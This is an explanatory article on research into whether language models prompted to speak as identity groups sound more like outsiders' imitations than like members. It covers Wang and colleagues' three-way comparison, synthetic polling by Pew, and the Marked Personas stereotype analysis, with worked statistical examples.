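# When language models speak as identity groups: the evidence that they echo outsiders

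## What it means for a language model to speak as a group

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. An identity prompt tells the model to answer as a member of a named group, as in "Speak from the perspective of a woman living in America." Academics, pollsters and market researchers use identity prompts to ask a model questions that they would otherwise have to ask people. Most of these uses require answers close to what members of the group would say, but the model's answers may be closer to what outsiders think members would say.

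One exchange from the summer of 2023 shows the difference. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) told GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to speak as a person with impaired vision living in America and give its thoughts on immigration (legal status, border security, family-based migration). GPT-4 replied in the first person that its outlook might differ from other people's, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" or the migrants' faces. It said its views came more from sounds, words and feelings described to it than from anything visual.

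This is a strange thing to say about immigration policy. Sighted Americans may have seen pictures of those crowds, but they also form opinions from work, family and what they read or hear, as blind people do. The prompt also covered colour-blind people, who can see a crowd. The reply reads like a sighted person's brief attempt to imagine being blind, with attention only to the blindness.

Three terms make that impression testable. An in-group representation is what a member of a group says when speaking as themselves. An out-group imitation is what a person outside the group says when asked to speak as, or about, a member of it. Out-group misportrayal is a model's portrayal of a group that is closer to the out-group imitations than to the in-group representations. Angelina Wang, the paper's first author, told Mother Jones it was like a movie about Black people in which white people did all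 the writing and even the acting. A single reply about the border cannot show that GPT-4 works this way, so Wang and her colleagues collected answers from both members and outsiders.

### Where the voice comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of passages collected largely from the web. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every token, which may be only a fragment of a word). If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, the penalty is −log p. This is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Over a vast number of steps, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty, called the cross-entropy. The penalty does not depend on who wrote the passage, so a writer's identity matters only where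 the text reveals it.

An identity prompt affects a language model's reply because the model continues whatever text it is given. If the prompt mentions a blind person, words that tended to follow mentions of blind people in the training text become more probable. The model picks each word of its reply partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. A researcher can therefore collect a hundred replies to one prompt, much as a pollster collects a hundred questionnaires.

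A model that has had only this training answers surveys poorly. Given a survey question, it may continue with another survey question. Developers therefore tune it further, usually on examples of instructions paired with suitable replies, and then on human preferences. People compare replies, and the tuning makes the kind they prefer more probable. The tuned model takes on roles readily, but it keeps the habits it learned in tuning and sometimes declines a role. Told to answer as a White man, GPT-4 in one case replied that an artificial intelligence has no personal experiences to report. Wang and colleagues met such refusals in fewer than 5% of cases for each model they tried, and ran the question again. When a model says something odd in a group's voice, the cause may therefore be the collected text, the tuning, or both.

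### What people put in an identity prompt, and why

Prompts that ask a model to speak as a member of a group vary in wording. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) extracted the prompts from 47 papers and sorted them by how they assign the role and how they convey the identity. A prompt can assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through a short mock interview in which the respondent has already stated her gender and race. It can convey the identity with a plain label, a category with its value filled in, as on a form, or a name statistically associated with the group, such as "Ms. Garcia". These choices may affect whether a model echoes outsiders, since the third-person form already has it speak about a Hispanic woman, as an outsider would.

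A prompt such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids" typically describes the user so that the model can adapt its advice to her, rather than asking the model to speak as a woman. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counts both kinds of prompt in its review of 63 studies published between January 2023 and April 2025. Gender appears in 25 of the studies, race or ethnicity in 17 and disability in 5. Only 35% of the studies discuss whether their personas represent real people.

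Wang and colleagues surveyed 15 papers, along with companies that sell simulated participants, and identified four reasons for giving a model an identity.

For some questions, the answer depends on having the identity. If a woman is asked "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?", any sincere answer she gives is valid, and there is no other standard for judging it. When Wang and colleagues wrote their paper, they had no exact example of someone asking a model such questions instead of people, but they expected to see one soon.

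More commonly, identity is merely relevant to the answer, as in opinion polls, surveys on workplace harassment, and the immigration question. This relevance is statistical. People with and without a disability may differ on average in their views of immigration, but a person with impaired vision could explain her view at length without mentioning her eyesight. GPT-4 instead treated a characteristic that may influence an opinion as the topic of that opinion.

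Other users want subjective judgements. Computer scientists need people to label thousands of messages as offensive or harmless, and readers of different backgrounds disagree about the labels, particularly when a message is in a dialect some of them do not speak. If a model could label messages the way a Black reader or a White reader would, it would save a great deal of money.

The remaining reason is variety. A design team may want many different reactions to an imaginary app that rents out other people's personalities, and may not care whether the reactions match those of any real group. Wang and colleagues point out that this reason depends on the other three, since naming an identity adds variety only if identity affects the answer. Developers also want variety when they train and evaluate other models. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes the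 collections they use, which contain hundreds of thousands to millions of invented people specified by traits such as age, country and education.

In the first half of 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tried to reproduce three of its own surveys with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), each real panellist got a simulated counterpart, whose prompt listed the panellist's age, race, gender, education, party, disability status and other characteristics, together with 71 further variables from an earlier survey, many of them attitudes. Pew also had a second model, GPT-5.1, play a social-science expert and write a short reflection on each person, which added an outsider's description to the prompt.

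Commercial firms have moved faster than Pew. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), the pharmacy chain CVS Health asked 400,000 simulated people, supplied by the start-up Simile, why patients do not take their medicine. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter cite cost, speed and access to hard-to-reach populations as advantages, although they promise that Gallup will keep simulated answers out of its published population estimates. Simile builds its simulated people from long interviews with real ones, and Pew's prompts included dozens of facts about each person. Evidence from prompts that give only a label, such as "a person with impaired vision", therefore applies only indirectly to these richer methods.

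### Measuring closeness

A test for out-group misportrayal checks whether a model's text is closer to outsiders' portrayals of a group than to members' own accounts, so it needs a measure of distance between texts. The usual tool is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A separate, smaller model produces the list, which is typically several hundred numbers long. That model is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. "Strangers grab my arm" and "people take hold of me without asking" share no words, but a good embedding model will place them near each other.

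For two lists a and b, the standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less to do with each other. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. With d standing for that distance, averaged over many replies, a model misportrays a group in the out-group way when

d(model, outsiders) < d(model, members).

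The inequality is weaker than it may look, because it can hold even when the model's answers are far from both sets of people. It can also hold when they are close to both, but if members and outsiders say nearly the same thing, the difference hardly matters. An embedding also combines topic, tone and opinion, so we can't tell from the distance in what respect two texts are alike. Two speeches about the border can be close together while recommending opposite policies. Shared stock phrases such as "as a blind man" would also make any two texts look more similar, which is why Wang and colleagues deleted explicit identity words before comparing anything.

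### Other ways to get a group wrong

A model can portray a group badly without echoing outsiders, and Pew's results contain good specimens.

A model can misstate a group's views without leaning towards an outsider's picture of the group. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 88% of simulated Americans said India had been getting stronger in recent years, compared with 30% of real Americans. This error doesn't seem to match any stereotype of Americans.

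Exaggeration is a portrayal that overstates how a group differs from others, regardless of whose view it resembles. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), 97% of simulated Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 42% of real Hispanic adults. For non-Hispanic adults, the simulated figure of 22% was close to the real figure of 25%. The simulation correctly showed a gap between the two groups but overstated it, at 75 percentage points instead of 17. *CoMPosT* (2023), a study of caricature in simulated speakers, similarly accepts that a persona can legitimately affect an answer, and defines caricature as exaggerating the traits that distinguish the persona.

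The answers to the World Cup question also show flattening, which means portraying a group's members as more alike than they are. Among the simulated Hispanic adults, 93% chose "very likely" or "somewhat likely", and none chose "not at all likely", which was the most common answer among real Hispanic adults, at 28%.

The comparison can't show whether this error was also out-group misportrayal, because it didn't measure what non-Hispanic Americans believe about Hispanic interest in football. Pew's explanation, stereotyping, is therefore a guess, though a natural one. If non-Hispanic Americans would guess 90%, the model echoed them, but if they would guess 50%, its figure was higher than everyone's, including outsiders'.

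An answer can resemble outsiders' imitations of a group without being false or exaggerating how the group differs from others. Suppose a model, speaking as a blind commuter, says the worst part of the journey is "crossing the junction outside the station". Suppose also that blind commuters mostly complain about strangers who grab their arm, silent platforms and touchscreen ticket machines, and only a few mention the junction, while sighted people imitating them talk about junctions, platform edges and missed stops. The answer is then closer to the imitations, but it isn't false, because a few blind commuters do say it. It may not exaggerate the difference between blind and sighted people either. If sighted commuters also complain about the junction when speaking for themselves, the answer makes blind people sound more like everyone else than they are.

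A single answer can't show flattening, which is a loss of variety across many answers. If the prompt were run a hundred times, the model might complain about junctions, platform edges and missed stops with as much variety as blind commuters show in their own complaints. It would then misportray them without flattening them. It might instead complain every time about strangers grabbing the speaker's arm. Those answers would be completely flat, but still closer to what blind commuters say than to what their imitators say.

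Inaccuracy is harder to separate from misportrayal over a whole batch of answers. Answers that are closer to those of outsiders than to those of members must differ from the members' answers, so a batch that misportrays a group is always inaccurate to some degree. But an inaccurate batch does not always misportray the group, as the India question shows. Researchers therefore have to question outsiders as well as members to find out whether a model errs towards outsiders.

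## The direct test: model answers compared with members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues questioned 3,200 people in the United States, 100 members and 100 outsiders for each of 16 identities. They recruited them through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to answer questionnaires. Four language models answered the same questions 100 times for each identity. The paper was published as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Its main result is how often the models sounded more like the outsiders than like the members.

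### The people, the questions and the models

The 16 identities were three races (Black, White, Asian), three genders (woman, man, non-binary), four combinations of race and gender (Black women, Black men, White women, White men), three generations (Baby Boomers, Millennials, Generation Z) and three disability statuses (ADD or ADHD, impaired vision, no disability).

Outsiders differed from members in more than the identity in question. Of the 100 Generation Z members, 59 were White, compared with 80 of the 100 outsiders to Generation Z. Of the non-binary members, 81 were in the two youngest age bands, compared with 49 of the outsiders. If a non-binary 22-year-old and a 50-year-old outsider write different things about guns, the reason may be their ages.

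The preprint doesn't print the instruction that outsiders received. It defines an out-group imitation only by example, as a "White person speaking about or like a Black person", which covers two different tasks. A sighted participant told to speak about blind people might write "they often need help", while one told to speak like a blind person would write "I often need help". Only the second task matches what the models had to do. If outsiders did write in the third person, the models would look more like members because both used "I". Outsiders told to speak like someone could also put on a performance, using slang or an accent they would never use in a sincere guess. It is hard to know how much either problem matters without the wording of the instruction.

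Everyone answered in free text. The first question was "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?"

Two political questions followed, on topics that varied with the kind of identity. Wang and colleagues chose them using the 2022 answers to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. For each of seven topics, they calculated how much a person's answer reveals about that person's identity. (The statistic is called adjusted mutual information, and it is about zero when the answer helps no more than chance would.) They kept the two most revealing topics for each kind of identity:

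- healthcare and criminal justice for race
- immigration and gun regulation for gender
- healthcare and gun regulation for race and gender combined
- immigration and criminal justice for generation
- immigration and climate change for disability

This selection gave real differences between groups the best chance of appearing.

Race and gender also had labelling tasks. In the race task, participants judged whether three messages were toxic: one vulgar, one written in African American English and one hostile to Black people. In the gender task, participants rewrote gloomy messages, such as a complaint about getting through the day on two hours of sleep, to make them more positive.

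Wang and colleagues tested four models from the summer of 2023. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, in their 13 June versions. The other two were small open models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B and Meta's Llama-2-Chat 7B. Wizard Vicuna's developers had removed moralising replies from its tuning examples, so including it helps to show whether the problem comes from tuning models to behave well. Each model received an identity prompt and a request for one paragraph of four or five sentences.

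### Six measures of closeness

There is no single correct way to decide whether a model's answers are closer to those of group members or those of outsiders, so Wang and colleagues used six measures and checked whether the results agreed.

Two of the measures compare vocabulary. They split each answer into single words and pairs of neighbouring words, then calculate what share of these items two answers have in common. If two answers contain 50 different items between them and share 10, the Jaccard distance between them is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. One measure averages this distance over every pairing of a model answer with a human answer. The other averages the distance from each model answer to its closest human answer.

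Two other measures make the same comparison using cosine distance between sentence embeddings instead of shared vocabulary. One averages over all pairings, and the other uses only the closest human answer.

The last two measures use ratings on a five-point scale. For the question about life in America, the scale measures how challenging an answer makes life seem. For the political questions, it runs from conservative to liberal. People rated their own answers after writing them, while GPT-3.5 rated all the models' answers. The first measure is the gap between the average ratings. The second, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. Suppose half of a group's members rate their answers 2 and the other half 4, while every model answer gets a 3. The averages are identical, but every member's rating would have to move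 by one point, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.

For each measure, a comparison counted towards misportrayal only if the model's answers were closer to the outsiders' than to the members' by a statistically significant margin. A margin was significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, were the model equally close to both groups. In the comparisons that didn't count, the model may have been significantly closer to the members, or there may have been no clear difference.

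### The nearest-neighbour measure, step by step

Wang and colleagues originally thought the best measure was the one that uses sentence embeddings to find the closest human answer. On that measure alone, the models strongly misportrayed most of the groups. The researchers added the other five measures to avoid overstating the finding, and accepted that this would weaken it.

As a simplified example, suppose people and models are describing life with impaired vision, and the embedding of each answer contains only two numbers. Each answer can then be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the measure depends only on its direction. An arrow at 0° is an answer entirely about getting around without sight, and an arrow at 90° is an answer entirely about how other people behave.

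The three members' answers point to 0°, 60° and 90°. The three outsiders' answers point to 20°, 30° and 55°. The model's two answers point to 5° and 40°.

1. Take the model's answer at 5°. The closest member is at 0°, which is 5° away, so the cosine distance is 1 − cos 5°, or 0.004. The closest outsider is at 20°, which is 15° away, giving a distance of 0.034. This answer is closer to a member.
2. Take the answer at 40°. The closest member, at 60°, is 20° away, giving a distance of 0.060. The closest outsider, at 30°, is 10° away, giving 0.015. This answer is closer to an outsider.
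3. Average the distances over the model's two answers. The average is 0.032 for members and 0.025 for outsiders.
4. The second figure is smaller, so the model counts as closer to outsiders. With 100 answers instead of two, a t-test then checks whether the gap is large compared with the scatter of the individual distances.

The member at 90° did not affect this calculation, because neither of the model's answers was close to it. It does affect the average distance over all pairings, which is 0.33 for members and 0.10 for outsiders. This gap is much wider than in the first calculation, and the member at 90° accounts for a good deal of it.

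That sensitivity is a serious flaw in the averaging measures. Suppose two members' answers lie at 0° and 90°, two outsiders' answers both lie at 45°, and the model reproduces the members' answers word for word. Half of the pairings between model and members have a distance of 0 and half have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.5. Every pairing between model and outsiders has a distance of 0.29, so the model counts as closer to the outsiders even though it copied the members. This happens because the average distance to a group grows with the variety inside that group, and here only the members differ from each other. Averaging over shared vocabulary has the same flaw.

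The nearest-neighbour measure gets this case right, with a distance of 0 to the members. But it also gives a distance of 0 to a model that repeats one member's answer 100 times. This matters less here, because such a model flattens the group but doesn't sound like an outsider.

### The counts

Six measures applied to four models give 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about life in America, and 48 on the two political questions combined. The table shows in how many of these the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members'. It includes every identity for which Wang and colleagues report that this happened in a majority of comparisons, either on the question about life in America or on the political questions.

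| Identity in the prompt | Life in America (out of 24) | Political questions (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | no majority | 27 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 |

The other 11 identities, including Black people, Asian people, people with ADD or ADHD, Baby Boomers and men, don't appear. White men and White women are also missing, which is odd given the result for "a White person". So the experiment shows only that models spoke as outsiders would for some groups, on some questions.

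The labelling tasks showed no effect. Wang and colleagues explain that identity made very little difference to either human or model answers in these tasks. If members and outsiders judge a message the same way, a model can't be closer to one group than to the other. The result is good news for anyone who wants cheap labels of this kind, but it doesn't show that a model can take a Black reader's point of view when it differs from a White reader's.

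The result for White people is by far the most consistent. The models leaned towards outsiders in 23 out of 24 cases, so three of them must have done so on all six measures and the fourth on five. The uncensored model therefore showed the effect on at least five measures, which means the tuning that makes models polite can't be the whole explanation. The results for the other groups don't support this conclusion. For people with impaired vision, for example, 18 out of 24 could mean that three models always leaned towards outsiders and the fourth never did.

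The result also holds despite the flaw in the averaging measures, which supply 8 of the 24 comparisons. If all 8 wrongly favoured outsiders, 15 of the remaining 16 would still favour outsiders for white people, 10 for people with impaired vision, and 8 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the averaging measures supply 16 of the 48 comparisons. Under the same worst-case assumption, the number of the remaining 32 that favour outsiders would be 16 for non-binary people, 11 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 10 for women. These are lower bounds, and the true figures are probably higher. Still, the political results for women and Generation Z were only narrow majorities, and they depend more on the choice of measure.

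White Americans, who are not a marginalised group, had the highest count of all on the question about life in America. Black and Asian people don't reach a majority on either kind of question. These results don't fit well with the usual description of the finding. The paper's own heading for them is about models that misportray "marginalized groups", and later writers have followed it. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from a company that builds simulated audiences, summarises the result as misportrayal that "falls hardest on marginalised identities".

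The experiment didn't find that models sound like outsiders most often when they speak as marginalised identities, though some results fit the usual description, "hardest on marginalised identities". Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are the only two identities for which models sound like outsiders in a majority of cases on both kinds of question, while the count for White people drops to 15 out of 48 on politics. Speaking badly for a blind person may also do more harm than speaking badly for a White person, but that argument doesn't depend on the counts.

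### What the significance tests leave open

A model can echo outsiders rather than members only if the two groups answer differently. To check whether they do, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of answers from within a group and 1,000 pairs that matched a member with an outsider, then tested whether the mixed pairs were further apart. They also tested whether members' and outsiders' ratings differed. In many cases they found no significant difference. The difference was clearer for some identities, and they give Black people and Black women as examples.

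Where members and outsiders differed most clearly, the models did not lean towards outsiders in a majority of comparisons. For some of the other identities, members and outsiders wrote similar things, so being "closer to outsiders" may mean very little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may not always be notable. Their charts also make the size of the gap hard to judge, because for the four text measures they show t-statistics, which grow with the number of answers as well as with the size of the gap.

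A model can be significantly closer to outsiders even when outsiders and members don't differ significantly, partly because the t-test on nearest neighbours treats the model's 100 answers as the sample. Suppose GPT-4 gives almost the same answer every time, so that each answer has the same closest member and the same closest outsider. If that outsider happens to be slightly closer, the test returns a very small p-value, even though the result depends on only two people. The test shows that another 100 answers from GPT-4 would also be closer to the outsiders in this set of humans, but not that the result would hold with a new set.

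The models gave repetitive answers. When asked for 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. On nearly every measure, all four models' answers varied less than people's.

Wang and colleagues made 384 comparisons across 16 identities on the question about life in America, and used the same 5% threshold for each. If there were no true differences, about 10 comparisons would still favour outsiders by chance (half of 5% of 384, because the other half of the errors would favour members). The three identities in the table have 57 comparisons that favour outsiders, so independent errors can't explain the result.

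The errors in the 24 comparisons for an identity are not independent, though, because all the comparisons use the same 200 people. The total of 3,200 participants allows for only one set of members and one set of outsiders per identity, so the same people must also have answered the political questions. If the 100 members were unusual in some way, that could affect a whole row of the table. The figure of 23 out of 24 is therefore better read as one strong result than as 23 separate confirmations. Different models provide some independent information, but they learned from much the same web data.

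Some of the answers collected from people were probably machine-written. One of the three authors read eight sets of 100 answers to the question about life in America, marked those that looked machine-written, and found no more than 8 in any set.

| Identity | Members who probably used a language model | Outsiders who probably did |
|---|---|---|
| Millennial | 7 | 4 |
| Man | 5 | 0 |
| Woman | 0 | 8 |
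| Non-binary person | 2 | 6 |

These numbers are far below an earlier estimate of 30% for paid online tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that people wanted to answer these questions themselves, since many responses were full of personal and emotional stories. The researchers kept the suspect answers because neither the time a participant took nor the text's similarity to a model's writing could reliably identify them.

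Even a few such answers could affect the nearest-neighbour measures. If 8 of the 100 outsiders pasted in text from a chatbot, the closest match to a model's answer is probably one of those 8, and the other 92 don't affect the result. For women and non-binary people, the suspect answers are mostly from outsiders and would make the models look more like outsiders. For men and Millennials, they would make the models look more like members. There are no figures for White people or people with impaired vision, so it is unclear whether this problem affects the two highest counts on this question.

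The personal stories point to another explanation for the resemblance between models and outsiders. Non-binary people can draw on their own experience when they describe their lives. One member, for instance, explained that they identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns. Outsiders and language models have no such experience, so both fall back on general statements about the group. The models tended to write about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as though all non-binary people used the same ones. If this explanation is right, the models would resemble outsiders because both lack first-hand detail, not because the models had absorbed outsiders' opinions. The resemblance would then be weaker evidence of where the models' portrayals come from, though the models would be just as poor a guide for a researcher who wants to know what non-binary people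 think.

Outside researchers can't settle most of these questions by reanalysis. Wang and colleagues released the models' answers but kept the human answers private, because they were personal and the consent form didn't allow their release. So nobody else can remove the suspect answers, correct the averaging measures or match members and outsiders by age.

The wording of the prompt is a smaller worry. Wang and colleagues tried four versions of the identity prompt, two of which added a reminder that the identity is only one part of a person. Answers to the four versions overlapped heavily for every model except GPT-3.5. However, they checked this in only one case, asking the models to answer as Black women about where they like to go on holiday.

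### Resemblance or exaggeration

A more basic problem is that, even in a perfect test, a model's answers can be closer to outsiders' answers than to members' without resembling either.

A model's answers can count as closer to outsiders' even when they are far from both groups' answers. On the five-point rating of how challenging life seems, for example, members' answers might average 3.0 and outsiders' imitations 3.5, meaning that outsiders think life is a little harder for the group than members do. If the model's answers averaged 4.5, they would be 1.5 points from the members' and 1.0 point from the outsiders'. The model would count as closer to outsiders, but it would be twice as far from them as they are from the members.

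The next table keeps the same members and outsiders and varies the model. All the numbers are invented.

| Model's average | Distance to members (3.0) | Distance to outsiders (3.5) | Closer to | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | members | 0.5 |
| 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | members | 0.3 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | outsiders | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | outsiders | 0.5 |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | outsiders | 0.5 |

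A model at 3.5 matches the outsiders exactly, while a model at 5.0 is at the end of the scale. Both are half a point closer to outsiders than to members, so the comparison can't distinguish them. Once a model is beyond the outsiders, the difference between its two distances always equals the gap between outsiders and members, however extreme the model becomes. The first row shows the reverse error, in which a model that badly understates hardship counts as closer to members.

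Text measures can have the same problem. If outsiders mention a stereotype more often than members do, and the model mentions it more often than either group, the model's words will tend to overlap more with the outsiders'. The model may be exaggerating whatever distinguishes one group from another, including differences that members describe themselves, without having learned anything from outsiders in particular.

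On the question about life in America, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern as in the example. Outsiders overstated hardship for racial groups and for combinations of race and gender, and the models overstated it further. White people are one of those racial groups, so the strongest count in the experiment comes from the kind of case where it is hardest to tell whether a model is exaggerating or resembling outsiders.

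In another check that supports the same conclusion, they compared answers for different identities of the same kind, such as Millennials and Baby Boomers. The models made the identities differ more than members did when speaking for themselves, and even more than outsiders did when imitating them. Echoing outsiders would not by itself explain this larger gap, so the models were also exaggerating the differences.

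People rated their own answers, but GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, which complicates the comparison. If GPT-3.5 tends to give a text a higher hardship score than its writer would, the models' averages would rise towards the outsiders' and past them, with no change in what the models wrote. The ratings would then show exaggeration where there was none, and the comparison would count it as resemblance to outsiders. This can't explain the results on the four text measures, which don't use ratings.

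One way to separate the two explanations is to look for groups that outsiders portray as less different from the general population than they are. Suppose that members of such a group rate the hardship in their lives at 4.0, outsiders imitating them answer 3.5, and the general population is at 2.5. A model that echoes outsiders should answer near 3.5, while one that exaggerates should answer above 4.0. The exaggerated answer would count as closer to members, so the experiment's counts may miss some bad portrayals. Another way is to compare the model's distance from outsiders with the usual distance between one outsider and another. The two distances should be similar if the model echoes outsiders, but the model's should be larger if it exaggerates.

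One of the models, speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, answered that it might be unable to read statistics or to "visually observe the nuances" of the border. Many people with impaired vision read statistics with a screen reader, in braille or in large print. Like GPT-4's reply about the crowds at the border, this answer looks much more like a sighted person's mistake than an amplified version of something blind people say about themselves. But it is one answer, and the experiment doesn't report how many others were like it.

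The counts therefore best support a modest conclusion, that for a few identities the models' answers erred in the same direction as outsiders' imitations. Whether they erred about as far as the imitations or further varies by question and group, and the evidence suggests that they erred further for race.

### Models after 2023

These results all come from models that are more than three years old. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in newer models that learn from the same kind of text in the same way, but they base this on their theory of the cause and can't test it with their data.

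More recent studies of simulated people have mostly not tested whether models echo outsiders. Dahiya describes misportrayal as a known failure, then evaluates a new system built to simulate small merchants who take card payments. The evaluation measures how closely the system's predictions match answers extracted from real merchants' writing, with no comparison to outsiders. Pew likewise compared simulated Americans only with the real ones they stood for when it tried to reproduce its surveys with Claude Opus 4.6.

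*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It compares the responses of 193 people with those of five open-source models, for 50 groups that each combine several identities, and finds that the two differ systematically. But it studies stereotypes, meaning what people and models associate with each group, rather than how a model sounds when it speaks as a member. With only 193 people, it probably also had far fewer than 100 members of each group.

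None of these studies repeats the three-way comparison, so they don't show whether a model from 2025 or 2026 would still sound more like a non-White person's idea of a White person than like a White person. To find out, researchers would have to recruit members and outsiders again, because the original human answers are private. Testing one identity at the original scale would take 200 participants. The researchers could publish the instruction given to outsiders, get participants' consent to release their answers, and have the same judge rate the human and model texts.

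## Self-descriptions compared with portrayals by others

Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) collected imitations of this kind from people, two years before Wang and colleagues released their results. In *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, they asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, and then to write a description as though they belonged to the other race, keeping their own gender in both.

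The participants came from Prolific, the website that Wang and colleagues also used, and their average age was 30. For the self-description, the prompt was only "Please describe yourself", and they had to write at least five or six sentences. For the imagined description, they had to picture themselves as, say, a Black man of their own age and write in the first person. The instructions told them that other people would read the text and that the goal was to convince them that a Black man had written it. Participants could not simply write "I am a Black man".

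This gave Kambhatla and colleagues four kinds of text: Black people writing as themselves, White people writing as themselves, White people writing as Black people, and Black people writing as White people. They trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort texts into categories, to distinguish real identities from portrayed ones. They then looked at which words the classifiers relied on. Such a classifier can work from word frequencies alone. It gives each word a weight, and words with larger weights have more effect on how it sorts a text.

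Some of the words that best identified a writer posing as another race were well-known stereotypes. White participants also generalised and stereotyped more than Black participants. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), which reused these texts to evaluate language models, found that the texts by White participants posing as Black were the most stereotyped of the four kinds.

This design is better than the later three-way comparison in two respects. The same White people wrote both the self-descriptions and the imitations, so age or education can't explain why the imitations were more stereotyped. The instruction to the imitators is also public, and it shows that they had the same task as a model given an identity prompt, which is to write as "I".

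However, the instruction also required the White imitators to make a stranger believe that a Black man wrote the paragraph, without saying so. They had to include something that signaled being Black, and a stereotype is the easiest signal to think of. Participants describing themselves were not asked to do this. A Black participant told to make his race obvious might have written some of the same things as the White imitators.

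The instruction can't fully explain the stereotyping, because Black participants writing as White people also had to perform, and they stereotyped less. This comparison isn't quite decisive, though, since there may be fewer stock phrases that signal a White writer.

Texts like these help in judging models because a stereotype in a model's answer is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a model speaking as a Black man mentions his height and athletic build in 30% of its answers. If 30% of Black men mention these when describing themselves, the model's rate is accurate. If only 10% of Black men do, but 30% of White people imitating Black men do, the model matches the imitators. If the figures are 10% and 15%, the model exaggerates more than the imitators do.

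### How *Marked Personas* compares words

Cheng and colleagues built their method on markedness, the habit of naming an identity only when it departs from what the speaker takes as the norm. American writers often mention that someone is Black or Asian, but usually refer to White people without mentioning race. Cheng and colleagues therefore treated "White" and "man" as the unmarked defaults and looked for the words that distinguish a model's portrayals of other groups from its portrayals of those two.

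The study used 2,700 short portraits, or "personas", written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the earlier GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). The portraits covered 15 combinations of race and gender, such as "Latina woman" or "Asian nonbinary person". For each combination, each model answered six differently worded prompts, 15 times each.

Cheng and colleagues found the distinctive words with an existing statistical method called Fightin' Words. For each word, the method adds the count from a larger pool of text to the counts in two sets of texts, then compares the word's odds of appearing in each set. The following example uses invented counts for the word "community" in portraits of Black women.

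1. The word appears 30 times in 10,000 words about Black women and 5 times in 10,000 words about White people. In the pool it appears 40 times in 100,000 words.
2. With the pool added, the odds are 70 to 109,930 for Black women and 45 to 109,955 for White people. Dividing one by the other gives 1.56, and the natural logarithm of 1.56 is 0.44.
3. The method divides this by an estimate of the random scatter, √(1/70 + 1/45), or 0.19. The result is a z-score of 2.3. A score above 1.96 counts as significant, so "community" distinguishes Black women from White people.
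4. The same comparison with portraits of men, where the word appears 12 times in 10,000 words, gives a z-score of only 1.6. "Community" therefore doesn't distinguish Black women from men, and it stays off their list.

A word has to pass both tests to count as distinctive of Black women, but only the comparison with White people to count as distinctive of Black people in general. The pool keeps rare words from producing extreme ratios. If a word appears three times in one set and never in the other, the raw ratio is infinite. Adding a pool count of 2 to both counts gives a ratio of 2.5 and a z-score of about 1.1.

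GPT-4's distinctive words for White people included "blue", "blonde" and "freckles", and those for Black people included "strength", "resilience" and "crown" (meaning hair). It described Asian women as "petite" and "delicate", and Latina women as "vibrant", with "curves" and "rhythm". Its words for non-binary people were mostly about gender itself, such as "identity", "norms" and "expectations", much as it brought up eyesight when writing about immigration as a blind person. Even after Cheng and colleagues removed pronouns and explicit identity words, a classifier assigned GPT-4's portraits to the right group with 96% accuracy.

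So far, this compares one set of model text with another and includes no human writing. It shows that GPT-4 described Black women in terms it rarely used for White people or for men, but not whether Black women describe themselves in those terms.

### More stereotypes than people, but different ones

Cheng and colleagues compared the models' portraits with the human-written texts from 2022. They used two lists of stereotypical attributes, one for Black people and one for White people, that Ghavami and Peplau published in 2013, and counted what percentage of the words in each text appeared on the lists. The models' portraits contained more of these words than the human texts did.

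This result doesn't show whether the models resembled the White participants' imitations of Black people. The percentages measure only how much stereotyped vocabulary a text contains, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether the models' texts as a whole were closer to the imitations or to the self-descriptions. As with the hardship ratings in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model that used far more stereotyped vocabulary than the imitations would still count as closer to them than to the self-descriptions.

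People used a wider range of the listed stereotypes than the models, which used only pleasant-sounding ones, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "ghetto", "criminal", "uneducated" or "lazy". This is some evidence against a close resemblance to human imitations, since a faithful copy would presumably have kept more of that range.

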